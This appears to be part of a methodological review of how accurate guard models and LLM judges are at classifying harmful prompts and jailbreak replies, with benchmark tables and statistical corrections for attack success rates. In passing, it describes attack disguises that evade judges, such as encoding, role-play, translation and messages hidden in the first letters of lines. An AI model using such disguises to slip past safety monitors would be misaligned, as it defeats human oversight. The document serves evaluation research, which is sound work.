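The labels are a more serious problem. About 85% of the items, including every harmless one, come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentences from the web. Its labels are scores from Perspective API, an automated toxicity detector. Harsh and colleagues called an item harmful if any of seven scores exceeded 0.5. Raising that cut-off to 0.6 would relabel about 18,000 harmful items, almost a quarter of the whole set, as harmless. The scores also average the toxicity of a sentence's opening and its continuation, although the paper describes the test as covering prompts only.

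So for most of the data, the study measures agreement with a toxicity detector. Llama Guard 4, whose policy doesn't prohibit swearing alone, caught 81% of the items about violence but only 12% of those labelled as profanity. It caught 92% of the small set of HarmBench requests.

The paper tests the effect of size by correlating recall with the logarithm of the parameter count. The correlation is 0.21, which is weak and could easily be due to chance with only 14 models. The correlation for accuracy is 0.53, but it depends heavily on three encoder models with fewer than 300 million parameters, two of which were built to detect hate speech or impoliteness. Neither correlation isolates the effect of size, because the models also differ in training data, policy and purpose.

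### Specialised filters and prompted frontier models

Some of the evidence for using large general-purpose models comes from BELLS, a benchmark from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA). *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compares five commercial or open-source filters with frontier models that were simply asked to classify a prompt as harmful or benign. The title refers to an argument in AI research that general methods using more computation tend to beat specialised ones.

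The test had 990 direct prompts and more than 5,000 versions disguised by methods such as encoding or role-play. The BELLS score gives half its weight to avoiding false alarms on harmless prompts and a quarter each to detecting direct and disguised harmful prompts. GPT-4 scored 0.926, and the best filter, NVIDIA's NeMo, scored 0.820. Meta's Prompt Guard caught about 5% of direct harmful prompts and scored 0.646. A filter that never flagged anything would score 0.5, because it would raise no false alarms.

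These results provide little evidence about guard models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. Prompt Guard detects jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safety training, and wasn't designed to judge whether a plain question is harmful. NeMo ran on GPT-3.5 with an elaborate prompt and scored close to Mistral Large, the lowest-ranked frontier model, at 0.825. Llama Guard 4, the only guard model in this size range, was tested only on the direct harmful prompts. It caught 63% on average across 11 categories, compared with 75–86% for the frontier models, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate for it. In one category, expert advice, it caught 47%, while none of the frontier models exceeded 30%.

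An accompanying post, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, explains that the team dropped Llama chat models because they failed to answer the classification question more than half the time. The team also didn't plot accuracy against model size, because most vendors don't publish parameter counts.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a successor study that shares one author with the first, reached a different conclusion. It tested 33 systems, including many of the guard models missing from the first study. The table shows results for 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless prompt-reply pairs.

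| Model | Type | Misses | False alarms | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | General-purpose | 3.9% | 6.9% | 0.44 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | Guard | 4.2% | 0.0% | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.2 | General-purpose | 4.6% | 0.0% | 1.12 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General-purpose | 5.4% | 0.2% | 0.76 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen (7B) | Guard | 5.7% | 0.3% | 0.37 |
| WildGuard (7B) | Guard | 8.7% | 0.0% | 0.18 |
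| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General-purpose | 8.7% | 0.0% | – |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | Guard | 17.7% | 2.7% | 0.32 |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | Guard | 82.0% | 0.0% | 0.04 |

In the leading group, no difference in detection between guards and general-purpose models was statistically significant, but the guards were faster. On prompts alone, Qwen3Guard 8B had the lowest miss rate, at 5.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 26%.

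The low false-alarm rates partly reflect an easy test. Waibl and colleagues left out borderline prompts, and an uncensored model wrote the replies. Each reply is harmful exactly when its prompt is, so a classifier could do very well by labelling only the prompt. Judging is harder in attack evaluations, because models refuse many of the harmful requests. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports that labels for prompts alone matched a judge's labels for the full exchanges on only 63% of 1,050 audited pairs.

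General-purpose models did have an advantage on disguised prompts. Dedicated jailbreak detectors flagged more than a quarter of harmless requests written in the style of an attack, and one, Lakera Guard, flagged 82%. Waibl and colleagues did not run the guard models on these prompts, so the results don't show how guard models would have compared.

### Seven judges on Chinese replies

*Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, September 2026) presents a test that includes the difficult cases missing from BELLS-O. Four large chat models answered 8,877 Chinese prompts, each based on a risky question or statement and disguised in one of 21 ways. About 20% of the 35,508 replies were harmful. The last column of the table gives the share of replies that each judge would label harmful, calculated from its error rates.

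| Judge | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Reported harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | 36.5% | 12.4% | 82.7% | 23% |
| Qwen3Guard, "controversial" as harmful | 39.8% | 14.9% | 80.1% | 24% |
| Qwen3Guard, "controversial" as harmless | 54.6% | 6.8% | 83.6% | 15% |
| MD-Judge (7B) | 53.2% | 7.7% | 83.1% | 16% |
| PolyGuard | 56.5% | 68.9% | 33.6% | 64% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 56.9% | 8.1% | 82.1% | 15% |
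| NeMo Guard (8B) | 74.3% | 5.7% | 80.7% | 10% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 76.9% | 3.1% | 82.1% | 7% |

Six of the seven judges have accuracies between 80% and 84%, barely above the 79.9% they would get by labelling everything harmless, but the share of replies they would report as harmful ranges from 7% to 24%. PolyGuard, the seventh, has a false-alarm rate higher than its recall. Its labels may have depended more on the risky request than on the reply, which would cause many false alarms here and almost none in BELLS-O.

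Two of the disguises, which hide a message in the first characters of successive lines, account for a quarter of the harmful replies. No judge caught more than 26% of the harmful replies to either one. These two disguises explain only part of Llama Guard 4's misses, because its recall on the other harmful replies was at most 57%.

Language and policy probably explain more. WildGuard's training data is in English. Yang and colleagues used an internal Chinese policy under which a faithful translation of a sentence praising smoking counts as harmful because it carries no warning. YuFeng-XGuard classified the translation as safe, while MD-Judge flagged it.

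The reference labels also came mainly from other models. Three frontier models labelled every reply, and a fourth settled their disagreements. Three human experts then checked between 20% and 80% of the replies, depending on how much the models had disagreed. For the replies that no expert checked, the test measures agreement with the frontier models, including any mistakes they share.

### How frontier models compare with people

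Newer general-purpose models are not reliably better judges of replies than older or smaller ones. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* compared four judges with human labels on 200 replies:

| Judge | Labels that differed from the human ones (of 200) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 |
| Llama Guard 2 (8B) | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36 |

All four used the same scoring rubric. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) separates missed harmful replies from false alarms only for GPT-4o-mini, which missed 13 of the 112 harmful replies and raised one false alarm. Sonnet 5 made five more errors than Llama Guard 2, a difference too small to show that it was worse. It was clearly no better than GPT-4o-mini, although it is much newer.

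Human disagreement limits what such tests can show. In the audit of 1,050 pairs in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, one annotator labelled 161 pairs harmful, the other labelled 103, and the judge, a Gemini model, labelled 163. The published agreement figures imply that Gemini missed 14% of the harmful pairs and had a 3% false alarm rate if the first annotator is right, or missed 9% and had a 7% false alarm rate if the second is. Gemini agreed with the first annotator more often than the two annotators agreed with each other.

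*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.86 between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and one human annotator on 185 replies. Sonnet's kappa with GPT-4o was 0.67 on a separate sample of 250, although the two models gave the same label 95% of the time. This kappa may be lower partly because harmful replies were rarer in that sample.

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (November 2026), a study of judges used to train other models, includes the most recent frontier judges. Of ten replies that people labelled harmful and the study counts as confident misses, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one, the same one that a smaller judge had already flagged. In the study's uncertain range, GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight of nine harmful replies and flagged 26% of the harmless ones, while GPT-4o-mini flagged 58% of the harmless ones. A larger judge may therefore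 help with doubtful cases while making the same confident mistakes as a smaller one. Ten cases is a small sample, and the two annotators disagreed on 29 of the study's 200 replies, so some of the apparent misses may be differences of opinion.

Agreement between judges is also limited evidence of accuracy, because judges can make the same mistakes. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a Llama Guard model's labels on 400 replies with those of a judge based on DeepSeek. The two agreed on 90% of the replies, but of the 62 that Llama Guard flagged, the DeepSeek judge rated 26 safe. Without human labels, nobody can tell which judge was right about those 26, or how many harmful replies both missed.

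### Size, fine-tuning, policy and prompt

Guard models with 7 to 13 billion parameters vary so much in accuracy that their size is a poor predictor of it. Miss rates within this class ranged from 4% to 18% on BELLS-O's replies, and from 37% to 77% among the judges of known size in the Chinese test. Comparing models from the same family gives better evidence about the effect of size, because their training is more alike.

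| Smaller and larger model | Test | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 32B | Safety-Flag | 26% → 9% | 15% → 19% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B and 8B, strict mode | BELLS-O, replies | 7% → 4% | 0.7% → 0.0% |
| gpt-oss, 20B and 120B | BELLS-O, replies | 21% → 5% | 0.0% → 0.2% |
| Ministral, 3B and 14B | BELLS-O, disguised prompts | 26% → 32% | 29% → 10% |

The larger model missed fewer unsafe items in three of the four pairs. The improvement was large for Qwen2.5 and gpt-oss, which are general-purpose models, and small for Qwen3Guard, whose developers had trained even the smallest version for safety classification. In the fourth pair, the larger Ministral mainly raised fewer false alarms, so a larger model doesn't necessarily miss less.

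Fine-tuning can make up for much of the disadvantage of a smaller model. At 20 billion parameters, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss, missed 10% of the harmful replies in BELLS-O, compared with 21% for the ordinary model. WildGuard's results against Mistral-7B in Safety-Flag also suggest this. But fine-tuning also teaches a model its developer's standard for what counts as harmful, as ShieldGemma's many misses show.

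The choice of policy can affect the miss rate more than a model's size or whether it is a guard model. The same gpt-oss-safeguard model missed 11% of harmful prompts in BELLS-O and 75% of harmful items in the test by Harsh and colleagues, where the testers supplied their own policies and most labels came from a toxicity detector. Counting Qwen3Guard 8B's "controversial" verdicts as harmless raised its miss rate on BELLS-O's replies from 4% to 11%, a bigger change than switching to a model one-thirteenth the size.

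Prompts matter most for models without a built-in, fixed question. Chat models in Safety-Flag changed their main type of error when Hu swapped two letters. Guard models that accept a policy at run time have a similar weakness, because someone has to write that policy. In *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison Artificial Analysis made in partnership with NVIDIA, the testers wrote their own policy text for gpt-oss-safeguard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma. They published every prompt, so another evaluator can reproduce the same classifier, which would not be possible from a judge's name and size alone.

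## An audit with 6,642 human labels on replies from attacked models

Attacks change how a model writes, so a judge that agrees with people on ordinary replies may do worse on replies from a model under attack. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Coin Flip for Safety* with 6,642 human labels and concluded that leading judges do, on average, "no better than a random coin flip". That conclusion is fair for the replies they tested, but those replies were an unusually hard selection, and there is good evidence that some of the same judges do much better on unfiltered replies.

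### What the researchers did

The researchers tested four open models on 100 requests from HarmBench: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-32B and two sizes of Gemma 3. They used five methods to get replies, from sending the request unchanged to running automated attacks. People rated each reply on a five-point scale of harmfulness. The researchers counted level 3 and above as harmful, which gave 1,437 harmful replies and 5,205 harmless ones.

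The researchers tested four judges: Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench 13B classifier and JailJudge, another model built for judging attacks. For the comparison, they cut the data to 2,746 replies, half of them harmful, so that guessing would score 50%.

### Results on the balanced set

Average accuracy was a few points above 50%. The HarmBench classifier had agreed with people on 93% of its developers' validation replies, but it was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to unaltered requests and 58% of the larger Gemma's.

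Differences like this can produce a false ranking of models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example with two models that each comply with half of all harmful requests. A judge is 80% accurate on both, but it misses 24% of the first model's harmful replies and 10% of the second's, and wrongly flags 16% and 30% of their harmless replies. It therefore reports success rates of 46% and 60%, although the models are equally safe.

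A poorly chosen threshold might have explained the low accuracy, so Schwinn and colleagues also computed the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold. This is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen harmful reply a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0.5 for guessing. On Llama-3.1-8B's replies, JailJudge's area ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so no threshold could have made JailJudge a good judge of these replies.

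Combining judges didn't help much either. For each reply, the researchers took the share $p$ of judges that called it harmful and computed a concordance score:

$$S = 1 - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The score is 1 when the judges are unanimous and 0 when they split evenly. With four judges, a three-to-one split lowers it to 0.19. On several of the 100 requests, the judges were almost unanimous and mostly wrong, so combining them in a panel would have given wrong answers with high confidence.

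### Replies that people never rated

People rated only replies that another judge had already flagged. This judge used StrongREJECT, a set of instructions for scoring whether a reply refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is. The researchers limited the human ratings to flagged replies to save on labelling costs. An attack test produces many replies, often plain refusals, and paying people to confirm that a refusal is harmless seems wasteful.

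The filter removes the replies that judges find easy, and this lowers measured accuracy. Suppose a test yields 10,000 replies. The first judge passes 9,000 of them, all clear refusals, and flags the other 1,000, of which 220 are harmful, about the same share as in the study. A second judge then labels everything:

| Replies | Number | Second judge correct |
|---|---|---|
| Clear refusals | 9,000 | 8,910 (99%) |
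| Flagged by the first judge, harmful | 220 | 132 (60%) |
| Flagged by the first judge, harmless | 780 | 390 (50%) |

The second judge is 94% accurate on all 10,000 replies. Its accuracy is 52% on the 1,000 flagged replies and would be 55% on a balanced sample of them, close to what Schwinn and colleagues found. Its false-alarm rate is 5% on all harmless replies and 50% on the harmless replies in the flagged set.

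The effect depends on both judges tending to misjudge the same replies. If the second judge's mistakes were independent of the first's, its two error rates would be the same in the flagged set as elsewhere. The study's results on agreement show that judges do share mistakes. The area under the ROC curve falls for the same reason, because comparisons between an obviously harmful reply and an obvious refusal drop out.

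The 94% accuracy is also a poor summary of this judge, which misses 40% of the harmful replies in either set. Its precision hardly changes, at 22% over all replies and 25% in the flagged set, so conclusions about how often a flag is correct are more reliable than conclusions about accuracy.

*OSReward* (2026), which tests judges that decide whether a computer-using agent has finished its task, found a similar drop. Every judge lost between 20 and 43 points of accuracy on a challenge set built mainly from failed runs whose records look like successes. The paper presents the set as a way to separate strong judges from weak ones, which is a reasonable use for hard examples.

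The counts by Wan and colleagues, whose annotator labelled every reply in the sample, also include two of the four judges. Averaging a judge's accuracy on harmful and on harmless replies gives the score it would have on a balanced set, which is 96% for Llama Guard 3 and 78% for the HarmBench classifier. These figures are rough because the sample had only 48 harmful replies, but both are far above the 50% expected from chance. In the Chinese test by Yang and colleagues, who kept replies of every kind, the same calculation gives between 60% and 76% for six of the seven judges, which is poor on difficult material but clearly better than chance.

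Schwinn and colleagues found that raters did not judge replies to be more harmful as an attack refined its prompts. They acknowledge in an appendix that the filter, which kept only flagged replies, probably removed refusals from the early stages and so made the starting point look more harmful than it was.

### What multiplying by precision leaves out

The researchers also estimated how much judge errors inflate published attack success rates. They multiplied each attack's reported rate by the judge's precision on that attack. If a judge reports success on 60% of requests and 40% of its flags are right, the corrected rate is 24%. Precision differed between attacks, so the correction changed their ranking. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate, which works by sampling many replies, had the lowest rate after correction.

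Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a similar reversal without human labels. They ran eight attacks on three models. One attack, which translates requests into less widely spoken languages, had the highest average success rate (96%) when a list of refusal phrases served as the judge, and the lowest (2.7%) when a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model judged the replies with StrongREJECT's instructions. The researchers read the 50 replies selected from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor helps with it.

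So the false alarms are real, and they favour some attacks over others. But multiplying by precision removes false alarms without adding back the harmful replies that the judge missed. With prevalence $\pi$ and miss rate $m$ for individual replies,

$$\text{reported rate} \times \text{precision} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{all replies}} = \pi(1-m)$$

Multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision always gives a figure at or below the true rate. If 300 of 1,000 replies are harmful, and a judge catches 150 of them and raises 50 false alarms, it reports a rate of 20%. Its precision is 75%, so the corrected rate is 15%, which is further from the true 30% than the reported 20%. A full correction also needs the miss rate.

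Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, shows how large the omission can be. Eight general-purpose models labelled the same 900 replies from Qwen2.5-7B as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. Llama-3.1-8B labelled nine replies as compliance, and the study's reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave eight of them the same label. Correcting for this 89% precision would lower the reported compliance rate from 1.0% to 0.9%, but Gemini labelled 152 replies, or 16.9%, as compliance.

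Llama-3.1-8B labelled most of the compliant replies it missed as evasion. Many of the attacks asked for an answer as a story or a historical account, and the instructions listed fiction and educational overviews among the signs of evasion. Of 900 replies from a second model, Llama labelled none as compliance, while Gemini labelled 128. The two judges still agreed on 78% of labels, because most of the replies were refusals. Human annotators who rated samples of both sets found more compliance than Gemini did, so Llama may have missed more than the comparison with Gemini would suggest.

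The 6,642 labels can't show how many harmful replies the four judges would have missed in an unfiltered test, because the filter discarded every harmful reply that StrongREJECT had passed.

### Many attempts and a single flag

Many evaluators let an attack try repeatedly on each request and count the request as a success if the judge flags any of the replies. False alarms then accumulate. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer to a certain request, and the judge raises a false alarm on each reply independently with probability $f$. After $K$ replies, the probability of a false success is

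$$1-(1-f)^K$$

| False-alarm rate per reply | 1 reply | 10 replies | 100 replies | 392 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 98% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

If a model is truly vulnerable on 20 of 100 requests, a judge that misses nothing and has a 1% false-alarm rate would report about 21 successes with one reply per request. With 100 replies per request, it would report about 71 if a single flagged reply counts as a success.

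The last column is realistic. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one attack, given 392 tries per request, succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B, and another, given one try, succeeded on 31%. They object that a model that truly complies 1% of the time has a 98% chance of complying at least once in 392 tries, so the two rates measure different things even with a perfect judge. With an imperfect judge, false successes accumulate over repeated tries in the same way.

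In practice, false alarms are not independent. A judge may flag nearly every reply to one request and none to another, in which case extra attempts add few new errors. The formula therefore gives the worst case for a given average false-alarm rate.

Nguyen and colleagues showed the effect on real replies by sending 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, with no attack, and collecting 100 replies to each at an ordinary randomness setting. In their main test, with one reply per request, the success rate was 0% under all three judges. When a request counted as a success if any of its 100 replies was judged successful, the rate was 100% under the refusal-phrase list, 80% under a fine-tuned classifier and 50% under the Qwen3 judge.

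One researcher then read the replies and put the true figure at about 42%, an informal count with no written criteria. If that is roughly right, repeating the requests exposed real failures on many of them and considerable judge error. Some replies counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request. A test with one reply per request would have missed both the failures and the disagreement between the judges.

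The audit by Schwinn and colleagues is most useful when any flag counts as success. The flagged replies alone then decide the score, so the filter doesn't undermine the audit. People rated as harmful only 22% of the replies that StrongREJECT had flagged. That share would change with a stricter or looser cutoff on the five-point scale, but an evaluator who stopped at the first flag would often record a harmless reply as a success.

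Flags can be weak evidence even when the sample isn't preselected. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) reports a human check of 855 pairs of replies from AI agents, with and without a memory of earlier tasks. The judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, caught at least 95% of the unsafe behaviour, but its precision was 0.50 to 0.69, meaning that 31% to 50% of its flags were wrong.

Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. At a precision of 22%, one flagged reply has a 22% chance of being harmful. If the errors were independent, the chance that at least one is harmful would be about 70% with five flagged replies and 91% with ten. When the same misunderstanding causes every flag, extra replies raise that chance only a little, and somebody still has to read them.

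### ReliableBench and JudgeStressTest

ReliableBench, one of two datasets the researchers built from their labels, contains the 41 HarmBench requests on which judges did best and is meant for future attack tests. Judges averaged 70% accuracy on replies to these requests. The researchers ranked the requests by accuracy, although the paper describes them as requests with strong agreement between judges. The difference matters because the researchers found that judges can agree and be wrong.

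Some of the improvement is probably luck. The balanced set has about 27 replies per request, so each request's measured accuracy is noisy. Even if all 100 requests were equally hard to judge, picking the 41 with the highest accuracy would raise the average by about 5 points if the four judges erred independently, and by about 9 if they always erred together. The reported gain is 13 or 17 points, depending on which of the paper's two baselines is correct. Testing the judges on new replies to the same 41 requests would give a fairer estimate. Evaluators who drop the other 59 requests also stop testing for the dangers those requests cover.

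JudgeStressTest, by contrast, contains 971 replies on which at most one judge matched the human label. To check whether replies chosen this way are also hard for other judges, the researchers left out one judge at a time and picked the hard replies using the rest. One judge with an overall accuracy of 54% was right on 17% of the replies that all the others got wrong. Its accuracy would not have dropped like this if the judges' errors were unrelated.

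Wrong human labels would produce the same pattern, though. If 2% of the labels in the balanced set were wrong and every judge was right about those replies, all 55 would land in JudgeStressTest and make up nearly 6% of it. A developer could use JudgeStressTest to find where a new judge fails, preferably after people relabel the replies. The judge's accuracy there would be a poor guide to its accuracy in an ordinary test.

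### Inconsistent figures and later versions

The paper contains several numerical errors. It gives the number of labels as 6,642 in some places and 6,442 in another. It also swaps the harmful and harmless percentages, although its counts show that 78% of the replies were harmless. It gives the average accuracy before the selection of ReliableBench as 57% in the text and 53% in a figure caption. None of these errors changes the main findings, but a reader who relied on the swapped percentages would think that most of StrongREJECT's flags were right.

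The paper first appeared in March 2026, and ICML, a leading machine learning conference, later accepted it. The conference's listing repeats the abstract, including the figure of 6,642 labels and the conclusion, and refers readers to a supplement for the data. No corrected version appears to be public.

No one seems to have published a direct reply or repeated the audit. Yang and colleagues cite it in their Chinese study, but they test different replies and mostly different judges. The most useful follow-up would be to have people label a random sample of the replies that StrongREJECT passed, which would be fairly cheap. Researchers could then estimate how often the four judges are right across all replies and how many harmful ones they miss.

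## Recovering the true rate from one paper's validation table

An evaluator who knows a judge's miss rate and false-alarm rate can use the share of replies it labelled harmful to calculate the share that truly were. Few papers give both rates, but some publish enough to calculate them. Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, wrote 60 harmful requests about threats familiar in West Africa, such as local fraud schemes and homemade guns. They put each request into English and Hausa and into four time frames (for example, asking how people did something five years ago), and sent the 480 prompts to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

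The paper's judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a prompted general-purpose model. It labelled 933 of the 1,440 replies harmful, an attack success rate of 64.8%. Two experts then labelled a random sample of 270 replies. The judge is not a guard model of 7 to 13 billion parameters, but the true rate is calculated the same way for any judge.

### Rebuilding the four counts

The paper's validation table reports 86.7% agreement between the judge and the experts (234 of 270 replies), 94.4% precision, a "false positive rate" of 3.7% and a "false negative rate" of 9.6%. The last two figures can't be false positive and false negative rates in the usual sense. A judge's overall error rate is a weighted average of those two rates, so it must lie between them, but this judge was wrong on 13.3% of the replies, which is higher than both figures.

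The figures make sense as shares of all 270 replies. Then 3.7% is 10 false alarms and 9.6% is 26 misses, which add up to the 36 disagreements, and the text also mentions 26 harmful replies that the judge missed. The precision narrows the number of hits to between 167 and 170. Said and Sani also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.692, and only 167 hits gives that value. They describe the kappa as agreement between the two experts, but the match suggests that it compares the judge with the human labels. In that case the paper doesn't report how often the experts agreed with each other.

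The reconstructed table looks like this:

| | Judge: harmful | Judge: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful according to people | 167 | 26 | 193 |
| Harmless according to people | 10 | 67 | 77 |
| Total | 177 | 93 | 270 |

The miss rate is 26/193, or 13.5%, and the false-alarm rate is 10/77, or 13.0%. With any of the other three candidates, both rates stay between 13% and 14%. Said and Sani comment that the judge is rarely too strict. That would be fair if it flagged 3.7% of harmless replies, but it flagged about 13%.

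### Working back to the true rate

With prevalence $\pi$, miss rate $m$ and false-alarm rate $f$, the reported rate $r$ is, as before,

$$r = (1-m)\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)$$

Collecting the terms in $\pi$ gives $r - f = (1-m-f)\,\pi$, and so

$$\pi = \frac{r-f}{1-m-f}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It works only if the judge does better than guessing, meaning that $m + f < 1$.

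For the 64.8% that Said and Sani reported, the estimated true rate is (0.648 − 0.130) / 0.735, or 70.4%. They call their figure a conservative lower bound, and the correction raises it, but only because the models complied often enough. With these two error rates, the judge overstates the harmful rate of any model that gives harmful replies less than about half the time.

Suppose the same judge flagged 10% of replies from a fourth, safer model. The estimated true rate would be (0.100 − 0.130) / 0.735, or −4%, which is impossible. A judge with a 13% false-alarm rate should flag about 13% of replies even from a model that never gives a harmful one. The lower figure could be due to sampling error in the validation data, or the judge may raise fewer false alarms on this model, perhaps because most of its replies are plain refusals. Evaluators usually replace a negative estimate with zero, but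 that zero is not evidence that the model is safe.

The mislabelled rates barely affect the paper's headline result. Putting 3.7% and 9.6% into the formula gives 70.5%, almost the same answer. For the safer model, it gives 7.3%, which is believable but probably much too high.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

With only 77 harmless replies in the sample, the Wilson interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 7% to 22%. The next table shows the corrected rate at both ends of that interval and at the measured value, with the miss rate held at 13.5%.

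| Reported rate | If the false-alarm rate is 7.2% | If it is 13.0% | If it is 22.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64.8% | 73% | 70% | 66% |
| 20% | 16% | 10% | −4% |
| 10% | 4% | −4% | −19% |

False alarms occur only on harmless replies, so an error in the estimated false-alarm rate matters most for the safest models. A validation sample that is adequate for a model that usually complies with harmful requests may be useless for one that rarely does.

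The miss rate and the reported rate are uncertain too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine all three sources of error. For $n$ judged replies and a validation set with $n_1$ harmful and $n_0$ harmless items, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{n} + (1-\pi)^2\,\dfrac{f(1-f)}{n_0} + \pi^2\,\dfrac{m(1-m)}{n_1}}{(1-m-f)^2}$$

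The first term shrinks as the judge labels more replies, which takes little effort, but the other two shrink only when people label more. A weaker judge makes the denominator smaller, which raises the standard error. If both error rates were 40%, the denominator would be 0.04, and the standard error would be five times the square root of the numerator.

The 95% interval for the corrected rate of 70.4% runs from 64% to 77%, with the small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues add. About three quarters of the variance comes from the 270 validation labels, so judging thousands more replies would narrow the interval only slightly. For a model with a reported rate of 20% over the same number of replies, the interval for the corrected rate would run from 0% to 18%.

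In simulations with 1,000 judged replies and 200 human labels, these intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals computed as if the judge's labels were all correct almost never contained it, except at a few true rates where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out.

### Prediction-powered inference

The human labels can also correct the reported rate directly, without any estimate of the two error rates. Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's rate over all replies and subtracts the average amount by which the judge overshoots the human labels in the validation sample. If $\hat{y}_j$ is the judge's label and $y_j$ the human one (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) on the $k$ replies that people labelled,

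$$\hat{\pi} = r - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(\hat{y}_j - y_j\right)$$

In the sample of 270 replies, the judge missed 26 that people flagged and flagged 10 that they didn't, so its total was 16 lower than theirs, or 5.9 percentage points. Adding 5.9 points to 64.8% gives 70.7%. The result is the same whether the number of hits was 167 or 170.

The table compares the available estimates for the 1,440 replies.

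| Method | Harmful rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels taken as correct | 64.8% | 62–67% |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 70.4% | 64–77% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 70.7% | 66–75% |
| The 270 human labels alone | 71.5% | 66–77% |

The judge's raw rate has the narrowest interval but is probably the furthest from the true rate. Adding the 1,440 judge labels to the 270 human ones through prediction-powered inference narrows the interval by only about one point on each side. All four intervals are somewhat too narrow because they treat the replies as independent, although the replies answer variations on only 60 requests.

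A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a factor $\lambda$, chosen to make the variance as small as possible:

$$\hat{\pi} = \bar{y} + \lambda\left(r - r_{\text{val}}\right)$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the share of the validation sample that people labeled harmful, and $r_{\text{val}}$ is the share of the same items that the judge labeled harmful. If the judge is no better than guessing, the best $\lambda$ is near zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction would divide by a number near zero. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that even the plain version has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples.

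Their proof assumes that people label a random sample of the replies under test. Lee and colleagues defend the older method, Rogan–Gladen, for validation data that came from elsewhere. It allows the share of harmful items to differ between the validation and test sets, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference gives biased estimates when that share differs, because the amount by which the judge overestimates it depends on the share itself. So an evaluator who can get new human labels for every test should use prediction-powered inference, and one who wants to reuse an old validation set has to use Rogan–Gladen and hope that the judge's error rates are the same on the new replies.

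Error rates measured on one dataset often don't apply to another. Of the replies that Wan and colleagues labelled, they judged 4.6% harmful, while the HarmBench classifier flagged 3.2%. Correcting the 3.2% with the error rates from the classifier's own validation set gives −16%, which is much further from 4.6% than the uncorrected figure.

### How many human labels a test needs

In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 human labels narrow the interval to less than 10 percentage points. The judge has a 30% false-alarm rate and a 10% miss rate, and its reported rate is 30%. This case is favourable because that reported rate corresponds to a true rate of zero, so the interval is cut off at zero on one side. By the same formula, a reported rate of 50% would require nearly 900 labels for the same width, split equally between harmful and harmless items. Labelling more of whichever kind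 contributes most to the uncertainty lowers the total somewhat, and Lee and colleagues provide a method for choosing the split after a small pilot.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how many of the labels needed in a human-only study a judge can replace. The answer depends on $R^2$, the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. If the human-only study would need 200 labels and $R^2$ is 0.7, then 65 human labels and 2,000 judge labels do equally well. However many replies the judge labels, the study still needs at least $200 \times (1-R^2)$, or 60, human labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) considers a judge worth using once $R^2$ reaches about 0.4, when each human label counts for about 1.5 labels in a human-only study.

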